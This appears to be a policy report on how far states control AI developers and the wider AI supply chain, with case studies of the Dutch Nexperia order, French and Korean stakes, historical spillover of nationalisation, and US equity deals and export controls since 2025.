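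The Korean project would come much closer to public ownership than India's stake in Sarvam. The government wants shares so that the public receives part of the returns, and it may set up a special company to hold the investment. Participating firms must match the public money. If they contributed an equal amount and bought shares on the same terms, the state would own half of the company. Officials have not settled the structure and could still choose a smaller holding or non-voting shares.

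Even this is a modest sum for a frontier project. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are about 230 times as large. Seoul is aiming to match the leading Chinese open models, which is more realistic than competing at the frontier. A Korean model some months behind could still keep public services running if foreign suppliers withdrew. Whether that is worth $3.5 billion depends partly on how long foreign open models remain available, since Korea could use them for much less.

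### Russia already owns a leading developer

The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, the bank that develops the GigaChat models. Yandex, the other main developer, is privately owned, but its independence is limited. In 2009 it gave Sberbank a golden share that could block the sale of a large stake, and in 2019 a public-interest foundation took over those powers and widened them. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 for 475 billion roubles, about $5 billion, to a group of Russian investors that included its managers and a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules required departing foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least 50%.

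President Putin can therefore give a leading AI developer instructions without new legislation. At the end of 2024 he told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. But he cannot order Sberbank to obtain chips that sanctions keep out of Russia. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train models, were the hardest hardware to replace. Russia has more control over its developers than South Korea does, but it is in a worse position in the supply chain.

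### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics, not the advanced chips that train AI. The dispute over it is still the best recent example of a smaller state confronting a company's foreign owner, because the government, the courts and the owner's home country all used their powers.

The company is based in Nijmegen and has belonged to China's Wingtech since 2019. Its European and Asian plants could not operate without each other. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test them.

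The Dutch economics ministry received its first warning about the transfers to the chief executive's own company on 18 September 2025. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, also had advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites, according to the official timeline, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025). Vincent Karremans, the economics minister, issued the order twelve days after the warning.

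Karremans used Article 2 of the Goods Availability Act. As quoted in a written question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it lets any minister give orders to whoever has rights over goods if the minister thinks this necessary to keep those goods available in preparation for an emergency. The Act does not require an emergency to have begun, and Taylor Wessing found no further criteria in it.

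For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff without the minister's supervision. He could, for example, stop it from closing a laboratory or transferring a patent. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans denied that the state had taken control and described it as a supervisor.

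The order reached factories abroad through the Dutch head office, which controlled the subsidiaries, but this required the board's cooperation. On 1 October, several directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist business court in Amsterdam, to investigate the company, and the state supported them. Karremans later explained that the court's measures made cooperation more likely because they could include removing the executive whose conduct had prompted the order (Oualhadj and Karremans (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*).

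The judges went further than the minister. They suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company kept the last share so it could still attend shareholder meetings and receive information. The two interventions had different purposes, but each made the other more effective. The court said in a statement on Rechtspraak, the judiciary's website, that the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

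China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda halted production of some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing began allowing exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive response to Chinese goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

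Karremans had said the order would protect Europe's chip supply, but in the short run the dispute harmed it. He argued that Europe would have been worse off without the order because Nexperia's European wafer production would have disappeared. That is plausible if his information about Zhang's plans was right. The court has since found signs of a badly handled conflict of interest, but its full investigation could last until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

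He also wanted Nexperia's European and Asian sites to keep depending on each other, but that dependence has largely gone. The Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, which found local suppliers and now says its chipmaking is nearly 100 per cent local (任 (2026), in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, for a Chinese state news site). Nexperia is meanwhile adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026) reported that its interim chief told a German newspaper in July that the worst shortages should be over by the end of 2026.

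Wingtech is suing Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in Amsterdam from Wingtech and others, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). On 2 November 2026 a Chinese court barred Nexperia from selling shares, assets or patents. Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech not to use that ruling to block a sale or a search for investors. Wingtech says it could face fines of up to €300 million.

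According to Wingtech, the court-appointed officials proposed that Wingtech keep Nexperia's Chinese business and become a minority owner of the rest. Evertiq reports that the officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake. If the officials did eventually sell control to outside investors, the Dutch government would have helped to change Nexperia's owner without buying a share. Dutch taxpayers would have avoided the purchase price, though carmakers and their workers have already borne some of the cost.

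### France buys a supercomputer business

The French state simulates nuclear weapons on supercomputers made by Atos, a heavily indebted French technology company. In 2024 the state obtained a special share in Bull, the Atos subsidiary responsible for them, which gave it governance rights and a right to buy sensitive businesses if an outsider built up a large enough stake. On 31 July 2025 Atos signed an agreement to sell its advanced computing division to the state for up to €410 million, including €110 million that depended on later results. The division had about 2,500 employees, and the two sides expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2026.

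The French state dealt with a willing seller that needed cash, so it avoided most of the conflict that followed the Dutch order. But unlike the Dutch government, it would have to pay for new products and cover any losses. In return, it could choose the managers and decide whether to sell the business again. Atos could not, however, sell it an independent supply of AI chips. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, Jupiter in Germany, is an Atos machine that runs on Nvidia processors.

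### If Washington took control of a lab that allies rely on

Suppose a European country used an American lab's model to help process benefit claims and defend its hospitals against hackers, and the US government took over the lab. A change of shareholders alone might not affect the service on the first day. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could slow it by putting American work first. An export order could end it within hours, as the Fable order did.

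The ally would have few legal remedies. It could not copy the Dutch order, which relied on a Nijmegen head office's authority over its subsidiaries, because a lab's London or Paris office takes instructions from a head office in California. Investment screening might give the ally a say over local operations if the US government bought the company, but not if it issued an export order, which transfers no shares. The ally could try to seize a copy of the weights from a local data centre, but the lab could encrypt or delete that copy, and US law could punish employees who helped to run the model. Even if the seizure succeeded, the ally would have a model that nobody was updating.

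Contracts could help with some of these problems. Kalash suggests that governments which support AI companies should require them to keep supplying critical public services. He also recommends escrow, in which an independent party holds safety documents or essential parts of the model and releases them if the company fails. These terms would be most useful in a bankruptcy. A promise to keep supplying a foreign ministry would not override an American export order, and Washington might also forbid the lab to place its weights in escrow abroad. A contract can still require the lab to return the customer's data and help the customer move to another supplier, which is useful if the order leaves enough time.

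Open-weight models offer better protection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government that holds a model's weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances. The paper overstates how close open models are to the best closed ones, and a government would also need chips and skilled staff. It wouldn't need the newest model to translate letters or sort claims, but it might for cyber defence, since attackers could be using a better model than its open-weight fallback.

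Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so governments that adopt them could replace one dependence with another. The risk is smaller than with a rented service, because Beijing could block future releases but could not withdraw a model already downloaded. A European ministry would also have to test the model for hidden behaviour and security flaws. South Korea's decision to exclude Naver over a few Chinese components suggests that some allies would not accept a Chinese model in sensitive work at all.

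Allies could also bargain with the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The US government would take a threat to restrict either seriously, much as the Dutch government did China's export controls. Carrying out the threat would be dangerous, because ASML's machines contain American parts, South Korea relies on American troops, and both countries need American chips.

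Governments would therefore most likely respond first by asking for an exemption. An allied government would try to get its hospitals and cyber agencies onto a list like the one that restored Mythos to selected American organisations, and would have a stronger case if it already shared intelligence or testing work with Washington. Meanwhile, it would need a second model running on machines it controlled. A ministry can set that up in advance for routine services at modest cost, but if it waits for the order, it will compete for chips and engineers with every other customer the lab has cut off.

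## How state control spreads between industries: causes and historical cases

The British government bought the country's telegraph network in 1870 and had taken over nearly all its telephones by 1912. The first takeover helped cause the second, which makes the telephones a case of spillover. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 and of the telegraph and telephone lines seven months later, but the First World War was a common cause of both takeovers. The order of events alone therefore doesn't show that one takeover caused another.

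### Five ways control can spread

The table sets out five causes of spillover. A government may face several of them at once.

| Cause | What triggers it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence on an input** | A controlled industry needs something the state does not control | A stockpile, a second supplier or a reliable contract |
| **Avoidance** | Firms or customers move to an unregulated substitute | Officials tolerate the leak or drop the original rule |
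| **Public money at risk** | A new competitor threatens something the state has paid for | The state sells the asset or accepts the loss |
| **Official skill and powers** | An agency has staff and legal authority that suit another industry | The agency closes or its powers expire |
| **Legal precedent** | The wording of an old law covers a new industry | Legislators rewrite the law, or judges read it narrowly |

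The idea that control spreads between industries that depend on each other comes from the study of European integration. In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas tried to explain why six countries that had put their coal and steel under a joint authority went on to integrate other parts of their economies. He called this process spillover. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) gives the example of transport, which governments also had to coordinate so that coal and steel could move smoothly across borders. Haas was writing about governments that gave up power to shared institutions, not states that took over companies, but dependence between industries can affect both.

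Haas first thought that spillover was more or less automatic, and expected it to produce a European political community by about 1970. But President de Gaulle of France paralysed the new institutions in 1965 by boycotting them, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared his own theory obsolete. He partly took this back in 2004. Niemann and Schmitter argue that dependence leads to further control only if officials find the pressure compelling. Officials are most likely to do so when they care a great deal about their original aim and cannot achieve it without the other industry. For example, once European governments had agreed to stop checking passports at their shared borders, they had a strong reason to agree on visas and asylum, because anyone one country let in could travel on to the others. Governments can also respond by tightening control of the original industry, or by giving up some of their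 control, which Schmitter calls "spill-back".

The economist Ludwig von Mises made a stronger claim about avoidance, in an essay excerpted by the Mises Institute. Suppose a government caps the price of milk to help poor families. Farmers with the highest costs now lose money on milk, so they use their cows for butter, cheese or meat, and families can buy less milk than before. The government can then abolish the cap or also cap the prices of what farmers need to produce milk. Capping those prices causes shortages of the inputs, and the government faces the same choice again. Mises thought the government would eventually have to control even luxury industries, because otherwise money and workers would move into them.

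Officials could repeal the cap at any stage, but they often add controls instead. *The Misesian Paradox* (Ikeda, 2016) gives three reasons: officials can't easily trace a shortage to the rule that caused it, controlled prices no longer reflect scarcity, and people who profit from a control lobby to keep it. Officials may also try to close loopholes people have found, according to the Independent Institute.

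In American freight, state control spread for a time from railways to lorries. The federal government had regulated railways since 1887. By the early 1930s they were losing business to lorries, whose operators could charge what they liked on interstate routes. In 1935 Congress gave the railway regulator power over lorry rates and routes as well.

Mises also predicted that partial control could not last, and would end in either socialism or free markets. Ikeda concedes that partial control has survived for almost 70 years since that prediction. He replies that particular systems of intervention do break down in crises, even if governments later start again, but he wonders whether this reply makes the theory impossible to refute. It nearly does, because a crisis counts as evidence for the theory while a long period of stability counts only as a delay. New York's rent controls are a good counterexample,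 because they date from the Second World War and have not led the city to cap the price of bricks or builders' wages. Legislators instead exempted most newer buildings.

When a government buys a business with public money, its control can spread because it wants to protect that business from competition. It loses that motive if it sells, as the US government did with its shares in AIG and General Motors after the rescues of 2008 and 2009.

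Officials often gain their skills and powers in a crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments grow quickly in wars and depressions, then shrink by less than they grew, which he calls a ratchet effect. His *Government Growth* reports that public spending rose from 7.5 per cent of American output in 1913 to 12.1 per cent in 1920, and from 12.7 to 26.2 per cent in Britain. Spending is a poor measure of control, since a government can give a factory orders without paying it more. Higgs's better evidence is that wartime powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings.

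Officials can later use those powers on a different industry. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. The Dutch order to Nexperia in 2025 also relied on an old law, from 1952. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to withdraw such powers, but they may keep renewing them, as Congress has done with the Defense Production Act.

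Legal precedent can extend control even to a technology that legislators had never heard of, as the British telephone companies discovered.

### Telling spillover from a common cause

To test whether state control spreads from one industry to another, we can compare how often governments take over the second industry when they already control the first and when they don't. If the rates are the same, the earlier takeover probably made no difference. If they differ, we still need to check whether something else led governments to take over both.

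In a hypothetical group of 40 countries, 20 take over their ports. Over the next ten years, 12 of those 20 (60 per cent) also take over their shipping lines, compared with 3 of the 20 (15 per cent) that left their ports alone. Spillover could explain this large gap, but so could war, since half of the 40 countries are at war. The table shows two ways to arrive at the same totals.

| Countries that took over shipping | Had taken over ports | Had left ports alone |
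|---|---|---|
| **All countries** | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| **If war was the cause: at war** | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| **If war was the cause: at peace** | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |
| **If ports were the cause: at war** | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **If ports were the cause: at peace** | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If war was the cause, three-quarters of the countries at war took over shipping, whether or not they controlled their ports, and no country at peace did. Countries that controlled their ports took over shipping more often overall only because countries at war were also more likely to take over ports. If control of the ports was the cause, the gap remains within each group. Among countries at war, 70 per cent of those that controlled their ports took over shipping, against 20 per cent of those that did not. Among countries at peace, the figures were 50 and 10 per cent.

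Researchers rarely have 40 comparable countries to study, and a result such as 3 of 4 could easily be luck. There may also be a shared cause that nobody has measured. The reasons officials gave are therefore useful evidence. These are most convincing if the officials had shown no interest in the other industry before the earlier takeover and cited that takeover before making their decision, since a reason given afterwards may only be an excuse.

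Britain's Labour government nationalised coal in 1947, railways and electricity in 1948, gas in 1949 and steel in 1951. The party had promised to nationalise all of these industries in its 1945 manifesto, and its election victory that year was the common cause. Because trains, power stations and steelworks all burned coal, the sequence could look as if control had spread from coal to the industries that used it.

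### British telegraphs and telephones

In 1866 an official estimated that buying Britain's telegraphs would cost £2.5 million (The Spectator, 1911), but the Post Office eventually paid several times that. The telephone reached Britain in 1877, and by the end of 1879 private companies had opened exchanges in London and other large cities. According to BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008), the Post Office took these companies to court to protect its new telegraph network from competition.

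An 1869 law gave the Post Office a monopoly on sending telegrams, and defined a telegraph to include "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". The telephone companies argued that Parliament could not have meant a device that nobody had invented. In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, decided in December 1880, the judges rejected that argument and held that a telephone was a telegraph.

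The judgment gave the Post Office control over who could run a telephone service, but private companies still owned the exchanges and the patents. In January 1881 the two sides compromised, and the Post Office began to grant 31-year licences. It bought the main private company's long-distance lines in the 1890s and took over the rest of that company's network when the licence expired on 31 December 1911.

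The 1880 ruling meets the test's requirement for a stated reason, because the Post Office cited its telegraph monopoly in court from the start and had no other legal claim to the telephone. A Treasury minister was still quoting the judgment to the House of Commons in 1898, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

The takeover at the end of 1911 also had other causes. Critics complained that the National Telephone Company, which had absorbed most of its rivals, gave poor service. According to a history published by EBSCO, there was no great enthusiasm for state operation, but many people thought local systems could never provide an efficient national service. Towns had tried to run their own telephones, but BT Archives found that only six of 1,334 local authorities opened a system. Most of the six soon sold theirs, though Hull kept an interest in its network until 2007.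 The telegraph monopoly gave the Post Office the power to end private telephone service, and the lack of a good alternative helped persuade Parliament to let it do so.

Evidence from Europe supports the idea that state control spreads between industries. Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, studied European telephones in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that the state's involvement in the telegraph was the main determinant of whether it controlled the telephone. State control of the two industries may have had a common cause, since European governments had long made money from postal monopolies and may have wanted to add the telegraph and telephone to them.

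State telegraphs did not always lead to a telephone monopoly. Wallsten notes that Scandinavian countries in particular allowed vigorous private competition. In Sweden, the state ran the telegraph, but its telephone service competed with a private company in Stockholm until the state bought that company's network in 1918. Countries that allowed competition and did not threaten to seize companies' assets had more telephones and lower prices, even in rural areas.

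### American railways, telegraphs and telephones

The United States had private telegraphs and telephones before the First World War, but regulation had already spread from railways to telephones. In 1902 only Louisiana had a state agency with authority over telephone companies, and by 1913, 39 states did (Wallsten 2007, *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*). Some states, such as Wisconsin, gave the job to their existing railway commission, so having trained officials with suitable powers probably helped regulation spread. The telephone company AT&T also supported state regulation, partly because it preferred this to public ownership.

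President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, when wartime traffic had badly congested them. In July 1918 Congress let him take over communications as well, and on 1 August the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, took charge of every telephone and telegraph line in the country.

State control may spread because one industry depends on another, as railways depended on the telegraph to direct trains. But Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* finds that neither this dependence nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking over all the telephones. The threat of a strike at Western Union, the largest telegraph company, was a better reason to take over the telegraphs than the telephones.

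Burleson's history is also evidence against spillover from the railways. He had wanted the Post Office to run the telephones well before the war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. His department published a report on government ownership of communications in 1914, three years before the government took over the railways. The railway takeover may have made his plan look less radical, but it did not give him the idea. The war led to both takeovers and gave Burleson a chance to do what he already wanted.

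Neither takeover lasted long. Telephone rates rose, the public turned against government control, and the companies got their lines back on 1 August 1919. The railways followed in March 1920. Congress had limited both takeovers to the war and a period around the peace settlement, and the government had paid the owners for the use of their property without buying it. The companies still existed and could quickly resume running their networks.

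The law that returned the railways to their owners also let the federal regulator set minimum rates and decide whether railways could issue new shares. This outcome fits Higgs's ratchet well, because the government gave up running the railways but gained powers over them that it had not had before the war.

### Atomic weapons, materials and reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of American atomic weapons, the materials in them and the reactors that could make those materials. The commission owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, along with the plants that produced them in quantity. A mining company could own uranium ore in the ground but needed a licence to sell it once mined. Private companies worked mainly as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

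Dependence on an input explains the US government's control of nuclear materials better than it explains the telephone takeover of 1918. A reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons. Congress could not give the state a secure monopoly on atomic bombs while leaving everyone free to make the materials for them. Supporters of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 openly gave this reason.

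The state paid for the bombs, the enrichment plants and the large reactors from the beginning, through the wartime Manhattan Project, and Congress dealt with all three in one law. It is therefore harder to say that control spread from one to another. There was also no private nuclear power industry for the state to take over. The Act is good evidence of why a state that wants to control one technology may also want to control its inputs, but weak evidence that control of an existing private industry leads to control of another.

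Other countries allow a rough comparison. Japan, which had no nuclear weapons programme, let privately owned electricity companies build reactors. Britain and France developed weapons and had state-owned reactors, as the spillover account would predict. However, both had nationalised their electricity industries in the 1940s for other reasons, so the state would probably have owned their nuclear power stations even without a weapons programme.

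In 1944 the Canadian government took over the country's main uranium company, which was supplying the Manhattan Project. Canada had no bomb project of its own, and it took over the company because of the American one.

By 1954 the American government had more reason to let companies into the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union had tested its own nuclear weapons, ending the US monopoly on the technology. American companies wanted to build power stations, and officials worried that other countries would lead in civilian reactors. That year's Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law let companies own it. It kept the enrichment plants in public hands until the 1990s, and it still controls the weapons.

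Licences and inspections let the government watch for misuse of reactors without owning them. Nuclear weapons had no private use that could justify the same treatment. The government therefore loosened control first over reactors, where companies had most to gain and officials could still meet their security aims.

### State-connected owners in China

The most detailed figures on the spread of state ownership ties come from China. In *Special Deals from Special Investors* (2020), Bai, Hsieh and colleagues traced the owners of all registered Chinese companies between 2000 and 2019. They call a private owner "directly connected" if it has a joint venture with a state-owned firm in which each side holds at least 10 per cent. An "indirectly connected" owner has a joint venture with another private owner who is linked to the state, either directly or through a longer chain. They measured each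 group by its share of registered capital, the money that owners commit to their companies.

| Share of China's registered capital | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| State owners | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| Directly connected private owners | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| Indirectly connected private owners | 4.2% | 18.2% |
| Private owners with no connection | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Connected owners account for almost all the growth in the private share. The number of directly connected owners rose from about 45,000 to 130,000, although slightly fewer state firms invested this way. The average investing state firm had three to four private partners in 2000 and 14 in 2019. Stanford University's SCCEI summary, *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, reports another 3.5 million indirectly connected owners.

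State control of entry to an industry can lead companies to seek state shareholders, as it did with the carmaker Chery. In the late 1990s officials refused to give Chery a licence to make cars, because they wanted a few large state firms to dominate the industry. Chery then sold a 20 per cent stake to the state-owned Shanghai Automobile, which legally made it a subsidiary and let it obtain a licence. It later bought the shares back. If anyone could have obtained a licence, the stake would have been worth much less.

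Private owners can also extend their ties with the state into new industries. The East Hope Group began in animal feed and used joint ventures with local state firms to enter aluminium and coal mining. Bai and colleagues found that owners expanded into more provinces and industries after they became connected. These owners were already growing quickly, so part of the difference may be because state firms choose successful partners. But their growth sped up after the connection, which suggests that the tie itself helped.

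This does not show that the state gained control of these companies. State firms are usually minority investors, with about 30 per cent of the capital of the owners directly connected to them. Indirect connections can be weaker still. A private owner may share one company with a state firm and another with a third party, which connects the third party to the state firm even if the state firm holds no shares in the second company. Indirectly connected owners account for 14 of the 19.4 percentage points by which the connected share grew.

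The state's own share of capital fell by almost half over the same period, so ownership ties can spread widely while state ownership declines. The spread of ties would be evidence of growing state control only if officials could use them to make companies' decisions, which can't be determined from registration records. Bai and colleagues also tested whether state partners tend to exploit private ones. They found that newly connected owners later attracted more private partners, which would be surprising if a tie to the state were mainly a burden.

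The economic benefit is less certain. The paper's abstract says the growth of these connections may have raised private-sector output by 4.2 per cent a year, but the main text gives 2.5 per cent. Both figures come from a model that assumes connections reduce the obstacles private owners face.

### When control stays put or recedes

State control spread most easily when the same equipment or material served both industries. The Post Office could treat a telephone line as a telegraph line, and a reactor could make material for a bomb. Railways needed telegraphs but could buy the service, as they had for decades. A state that can reliably buy an input has much less reason to take over the supplier, which is why most governments that own railways don't also own steelworks.

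It also matters whether the companies' rights or the government's expire first. In Britain the private telephone companies held 31-year licences, so the Post Office only had to wait for them to run out. In the United States the government's wartime powers were temporary, and officials who wanted to keep the telephones would have had to persuade Congress to change the law. Burleson had wanted public ownership for years, but he had to give the lines back less than nine months after the fighting stopped in November 1918.

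State control is harder to reverse when the old owners have gone. The American telephone companies kept their shares and much of their management, so they could resume control overnight. In Britain, the government bought the National Telephone Company's assets and the company closed. To return the telephones to private ownership, the government had to create a new company and find investors, which it did not do until 1984.

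Regulation is easier to undo than state ownership, because regulated companies still have private owners and managers, but repeal still needs supporters. American trucking companies liked rules that kept out competitors, while the customers who paid higher prices were scattered. Congress removed most of the controls only in 1980, two years after it had started to deregulate airlines. In both industries the government eventually repealed controls instead of adding more, which was the other course Mises had described.

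Deregulation may also spread from one industry to another. Ikeda (2004), in *The Dynamics of Interventionism*, defines the process he studies to include periods when government contracts as well as when it expands. Early results from airline deregulation gave reformers a working example when they turned to trucking. But the high inflation of the 1970s had already made politicians in both parties keen to lower prices, so here too a common cause could explain much of the sequence.

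## Whether state control has spread through the AI supply chain since 2025

Since 2025 the US government has bought shares in mineral, chip and quantum-computing companies, extended its chip export controls to cloud computing, and tried to exclude Anthropic from far more than defence work. Any of these steps could have spilled over from an earlier one, or they could share a cause, most obviously rivalry with China. The case for spillover is strongest for the export controls and weakest for the shareholdings.

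### Forty-three deals

By late October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals, together worth about $30 billion, that gave the government shares in private companies or warrants to buy them, according to Mint. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that keeps a public tracker of the deals, had counted 16 in *How the Government Invests* before a burst of quantum-computing deals in May.

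The number of deals has grown much faster than their total value. In July the tracker listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*. The next 13 added only about $3 billion. Intel alone accounts for $8.9 billion.

Mint counts 14 of the 43 deals in chips, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing. The few others probably include a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket-motor business (Washington Technology, *Government equity investments open a new frontier for industry*, 2026), which has little to do with AI.

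These sector totals are rough. The chip deals seem to include two companies developing fusion power, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and an industrial minerals miner, Sibelco. The Commerce Department announced all three deals in October, along with one for a chip company, Vertical Semiconductor. Without those three, the chip total would fall to 11.

Trackers also count different things. The Cato Institute counts companies and had 41 in December, but in August it had counted 31 deals, according to its *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, from the investment bank Jefferies, gave 37 for roughly the same time. The Council's July figures for each agency add up to 32 deals, two more than its total, presumably because some deals involve more than one agency.

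Many of the deals are also unfinished. Most of the quantum deals had not closed by late October, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, described them as closer to term sheets than signed agreements. According to Stoll, in *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies*, seven companies in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, signed only letters of intent in July. The tally therefore includes stakes that the government has announced but does not yet own.

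The government's AI-related holdings are nearly all in minerals, energy and chips, the lowest layers of the supply chain. None of the deals covers a frontier lab, and neither OpenAI's offer of shares nor Trump's interest in Nvidia has produced an agreement.

### From MP Materials to quantum computing

The table lists the main deals in date order. Some of the 2025 entries come from the Washington Examiner's *List*, and the date of the quantum deals comes from moeonmargin's *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder*.

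| Announced | Company | Business | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2025** | MP Materials | Rare earths and magnets | $400 million of preferred stock, plus a warrant |
| **August 2025** | Intel | Chips | 9.9 per cent stake |
| **October 2025** | Trilogy Metals | Mineral exploration | 10 per cent for $35.6 million |
| **November 2025** | Vulcan Elements | Magnets | $50 million of equity, plus warrants and a $620 million loan |
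| **December 2025** | xLight | Lasers for chipmaking | $150 million; final in June 2026 |
| **May 2026** | IBM and eight others | Quantum computing | $1 billion for IBM; most deals still open in October |
| **July 2026** | GlobalFoundries and six others | Chips and related technology | Letters of intent |
| **October 2026** | Vertical Semiconductor and three others | Chips, fusion power and minerals | $389 million in total |

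China's export controls were the main cause of the US government's deal with MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and American factories faced shutdowns. In July the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP, buy its magnets for ten years and guarantee it a minimum price. The deal included a warrant to buy more shares, which could bring the government's stake to about 15 per cent.

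On 24 July, soon after the MP deal, the trade adviser Peter Navarro and David Copley of the National Security Council met ten rare-earth producers, along with Apple, Microsoft and Corning. The two officials said the deal was "not a one-off" and that similar agreements were on the way, according to *US mulls REE price floor to lift output*. This is the clearest case of officials citing an earlier deal as a model for later ones.

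Later deals copied only part of the Pentagon's deal with MP. By January 2026 the government had taken stakes in Lithium Americas, Trilogy Metals and USA Rare Earth without offering any of them a guaranteed price (BNN Bloomberg, *US moves away from critical mineral price floors*, 2026). MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, had pointed out that few companies own everything from the mine to the magnet factory (*US rare earths champion says Pentagon deal not easily replicable*). A price guarantee can also cost taxpayers money for years, while shares may rise in value.

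There is less reason to think that the MP deal led to the Intel deal six weeks later. CSIS links the Intel stake to a different weakness: Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and Intel is the only US-based company that can make them. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called Intel "a very, very special circumstance" because the government already owed it so much in chip subsidies, according to StratNews Global's *White House hints at more equity stakes after Intel deal*.

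Hassett still expected more deals, and his reason was that Trump had said since his campaign that the United States should build up a sovereign wealth fund. That is evidence for a common cause, because a president who wants shares in general may buy into chips after minerals simply because a chip company was next to need something from him. Trump also hoped for "many more cases like it" (Free Malaysia Today's *Trump advisor says US may take stakes in other firms after Intel*, 2025). More recently, officials have said that he regularly looks for ways to earn taxpayers a return from companies that want federal help (Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*).

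China's mineral controls also explain the later deals less well than the early ones. Nine of the first 16 deals were in critical minerals, but as few as seven of the next 27 were in materials of any kind. Fear of depending on China, a much broader motive than a shortage of magnets, could still explain many of the others.

### How chip money reached the mines

The best evidence of spillover among the shareholdings is how officials used money from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress provided for chip factories and their supply chains. After the Commerce Department turned Intel's grants into shares, it used CHIPS money to buy its stake in Vulcan, a magnet maker, and committed $210 million to a smelter that Korea Zinc plans to build in Tennessee. In June 2026 it offered USA Rare Earth up to $277 million, and the company agreed to issue 16.1 million shares and 17.6 million warrants to the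 government as part of a larger financing.

Chipmakers need some of these minerals, such as gallium and germanium, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* warns that paying for a mineral-processing venture may go beyond what Congress intended. An office with money, lawyers and dealmakers for one industry was using them in another, as the Post Office once did with telephones. The Commerce Department has arranged deals with 27 of the 41 companies on Cato's list. In this case control spread down the supply chain, from chips to minerals, not up towards models.

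A simpler explanation for much of the list is that the government buys stakes in companies when it already has something to trade. Most of the companies had won federal contracts or financial help before the administration began acquiring stakes, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. Trilogy needed approval for a road to its Alaskan mining sites and reportedly gave up shares to get it. Nvidia had no grants to convert, and the leading labs seem to have none either, which may be why the government owns part of Intel but none of OpenAI.

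Officials have also tried to acquire a stake in a company without using existing grants. In July 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked for 51 per cent of Pure Lithium, the battery start-up in Cato's title. He proposed to build a battery factory with $1 billion of the money that Japan had promised to invest in the United States as part of a trade deal. None of that money would have gone to Pure Lithium. The company offered 9.9 per cent, the same proportion as the Intel stake, but the department insisted on 51, and Pure Lithium rejected the deal.

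That demand was for control, which the government did not get at Intel. The company that received the demand could refuse because it depended very little on the government. One failed negotiation is weak evidence, but it suggests that the public list understates how far officials have tried to go.

### Export controls on tools and cloud computing

The original US export-control rule of October 2022 covered both chips and the machines that make them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The controls therefore did not spread from one to the other. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them, since a ban on chips alone would have encouraged Chinese companies to buy the machines instead.

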